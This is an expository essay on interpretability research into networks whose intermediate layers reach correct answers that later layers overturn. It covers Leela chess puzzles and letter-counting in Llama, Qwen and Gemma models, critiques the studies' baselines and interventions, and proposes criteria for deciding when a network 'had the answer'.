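The full network solved 88.6 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each with a known winning line. An earlier layer had solved some of the puzzles that the full network missed. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles "forgotten" and found them in all six Leela networks they tested.

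For a larger sample, they searched about 900,000 puzzles and kept those that met four conditions:

1. The winning line has at least three moves, counting both players' moves.
2. A weaker network gives the correct first move a probability below 5 percent, and the opponent's reply more than 70 percent.
3. The correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the last.
4. In the positions that follow, the full network gives each of the player's remaining correct moves more than 50 percent.

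This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

### How often some layer is right by chance

The third condition accepts a correct move from any intermediate layer, which creates a selection problem. If 15 layers were each right 10 percent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one of them was right would be

1 − 0.9^15 = 0.79.

Neighboring layers share most of their state, so the true figure for them would be lower. But the top move changes often in this network, and each change gives the correct move another chance to rank first.

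A layer can also rank the correct move first without calculating what follows. In 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that tends to rank such moves highly will sometimes put the right one first.

The filters deal with only part of this. Requiring a low probability from the weaker network removes solutions that simple rules of thumb would find, which makes lucky hits rarer but doesn't show how many remain. The fourth condition shows that the network can continue the winning line after someone else has played the first move, but not what it had worked out in the original position. No filter requires the correct move to lead by a margin or to stay on top for more than one layer.

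A direct baseline would measure how often a wrong move ranks first at some intermediate layer, using for each puzzle a wrong move of the same type and with a similar final probability as the correct one. Only the amount by which correct moves exceed this rate would count as evidence. Sandmann and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

The paper does report results for a single fixed layer, the second-to-last. Its top move was correct in 43.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles and in 76.7 percent of 23,601 similarly filtered puzzles that the full network gets right. Even in this collection, stopping one layer early would therefore lose more puzzles (about 5,500) than it would gain (about 3,800).

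### Tests of look-ahead

The study's interventions are better evidence against the chance objection than its filters are. Earlier research had found that the same network represents moves several steps ahead, and that information about the destination square of the third move in a line influences the choice of the first move.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network also looks ahead in forgotten puzzles. They changed each position slightly to weaken the solution, for example by adding a pawn. They then copied the state of one square at a time from the altered run into the original run. They counted look-ahead as present if copying the third move's square caused a larger drop in the log odds of the correct first move than 95 percent of copies at random squares did. They found look-ahead in 85.9 percent of the 5,597 puzzles suited to the test, compared with about 5 percent expected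 by chance.

This is strong evidence that the third move's square affects the probability of the correct first move, but it doesn't show that look-ahead put that move on top at an earlier layer. To test this, the researchers cut the single connection in a layer 12 attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was on top at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection removed the move from the top in 29.9 percent of the puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did so in only 9.8 percent.

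A head in layer 13 has a similar connection that can partly replace the first. Cutting both connections removed the correct move from the top in 32.2 percent of the 3,781 forgotten puzzles where it ranked first at the second-to-last layer, compared with 8.4 percent for control cuts. The difference is about 900 puzzles, or roughly a tenth of the full 8,648. In these puzzles, the early correct move depended on look-ahead rather than a lucky guess. The true number is probably higher because the information can also travel by other routes, but the study doesn't establish this.

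### Steering away from safe moves

To find out what overturns the solutions, the researchers scored each layer's favored moves for concepts such as king safety and threats, using formulas from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. The last layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. In 68.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

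If a preference for safety causes the errors, weakening it should restore the solutions. The researchers averaged over ordinary positions to calculate the direction in the state that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. At layer 13, they shifted every square's state in the opposite direction by half the average length of a state. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also among the 10,000 used to choose the setting.

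On those 10,000 general puzzles, they chose the strength of the push on one half and tested it on the other. The share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, well above the average result for 50 random directions. So neither a lucky choice of strength nor simply disturbing the state can explain the gain.

But steering doesn't show whether an earlier layer had found the answer. On the general puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 62.4 percent of the forgotten ones and 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. The network solved 519 additional puzzles in all, and these shares imply that about 280 of them were forgotten puzzles and about 240, nearly half, were puzzles that no layer had solved. With the push, the network also failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

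A general push toward attacking moves should help with puzzles, whether or not the network has calculated the line. The success rate could be higher on forgotten puzzles because the network had already found their solutions, or only because the correct moves were close to being chosen, as their rank at an earlier layer suggests. The result is therefore good evidence that a preference for safe moves makes the network miss solutions, but weaker evidence that it had found each of them.

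The final move is almost certainly a mistake by the standard of the network's own training, which teaches it to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. It is less clear that language models make a mistake when they follow switched labels, since their training rewards continuing the pattern in a text.

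### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that language models often work out how many times a letter occurs in a word, but that the last layers then suppress the answer. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time, and the models' accuracy was close to that.

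Linear probes read the correct count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers, even for words they were not trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

Datta and colleagues looked for evidence of suppression by applying the logit lens to about 100 prompts that a model had answered incorrectly. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the answer the model eventually gave. This gap widened near the end of the network, and the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual wrong answer by about 30 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 percent in Llama-3.2-3B.

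Choosing only wrong answers guarantees that the gap ends above zero. The gap can also widen when the network suppresses nothing. Suppose the correct answer is "2", and an earlier layer gives "1" and "2" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04, while the last layer gives them 0.50 and 0.40. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.10, even though the correct answer has become ten times as likely and the ratio between the two probabilities hasn't changed. Using the log ratio instead would avoid this problem.

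Qwen2.5-3B also answers "1" to almost every prompt. If its last layers raise the probability of "1" regardless of the word, they will seem to suppress the correct answer when the count is 2 and to support it when the count is 1. Running the lens on all the prompts would show whether the last layers suppress a computed answer or favor "1" whatever the word is.

The researchers also copied activity between pairs of prompts with different correct counts. When they copied the activity of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer from a prompt the model had answered correctly into the run on the other prompt, the second run favored the first prompt's answer less, by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two runs. This is evidence of some late interference with the correct answer, but it doesn't show that an earlier layer had predicted that answer.

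### When a network "had the answer"

Before seeing which layers are right, a researcher needs to fix a criterion for when a network counts as having had the answer. The criterion could be that the correct answer ranks first at one layer used for all inputs, or that it leads by a set margin over several consecutive layers. A criterion chosen using one set of inputs should then be tested on another.

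The result also needs a chance baseline that uses the same criterion. If a correct prediction at any layer counts, the baseline must measure how often a comparable wrong answer appears as the prediction at any of the same layers. The same table should report changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because a layer that overturns some correct answers may still improve accuracy overall.

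Finally, an intervention has to link the early answer to a computation that could have produced it. Cutting the look-ahead connection in the chess network provides this link, because it makes the correct move lose first place at a layer chosen in advance far more often than control cuts do. Restoring the answer by changing a later layer is weaker evidence, unless the same change rarely produces correct answers when no earlier layer had them.
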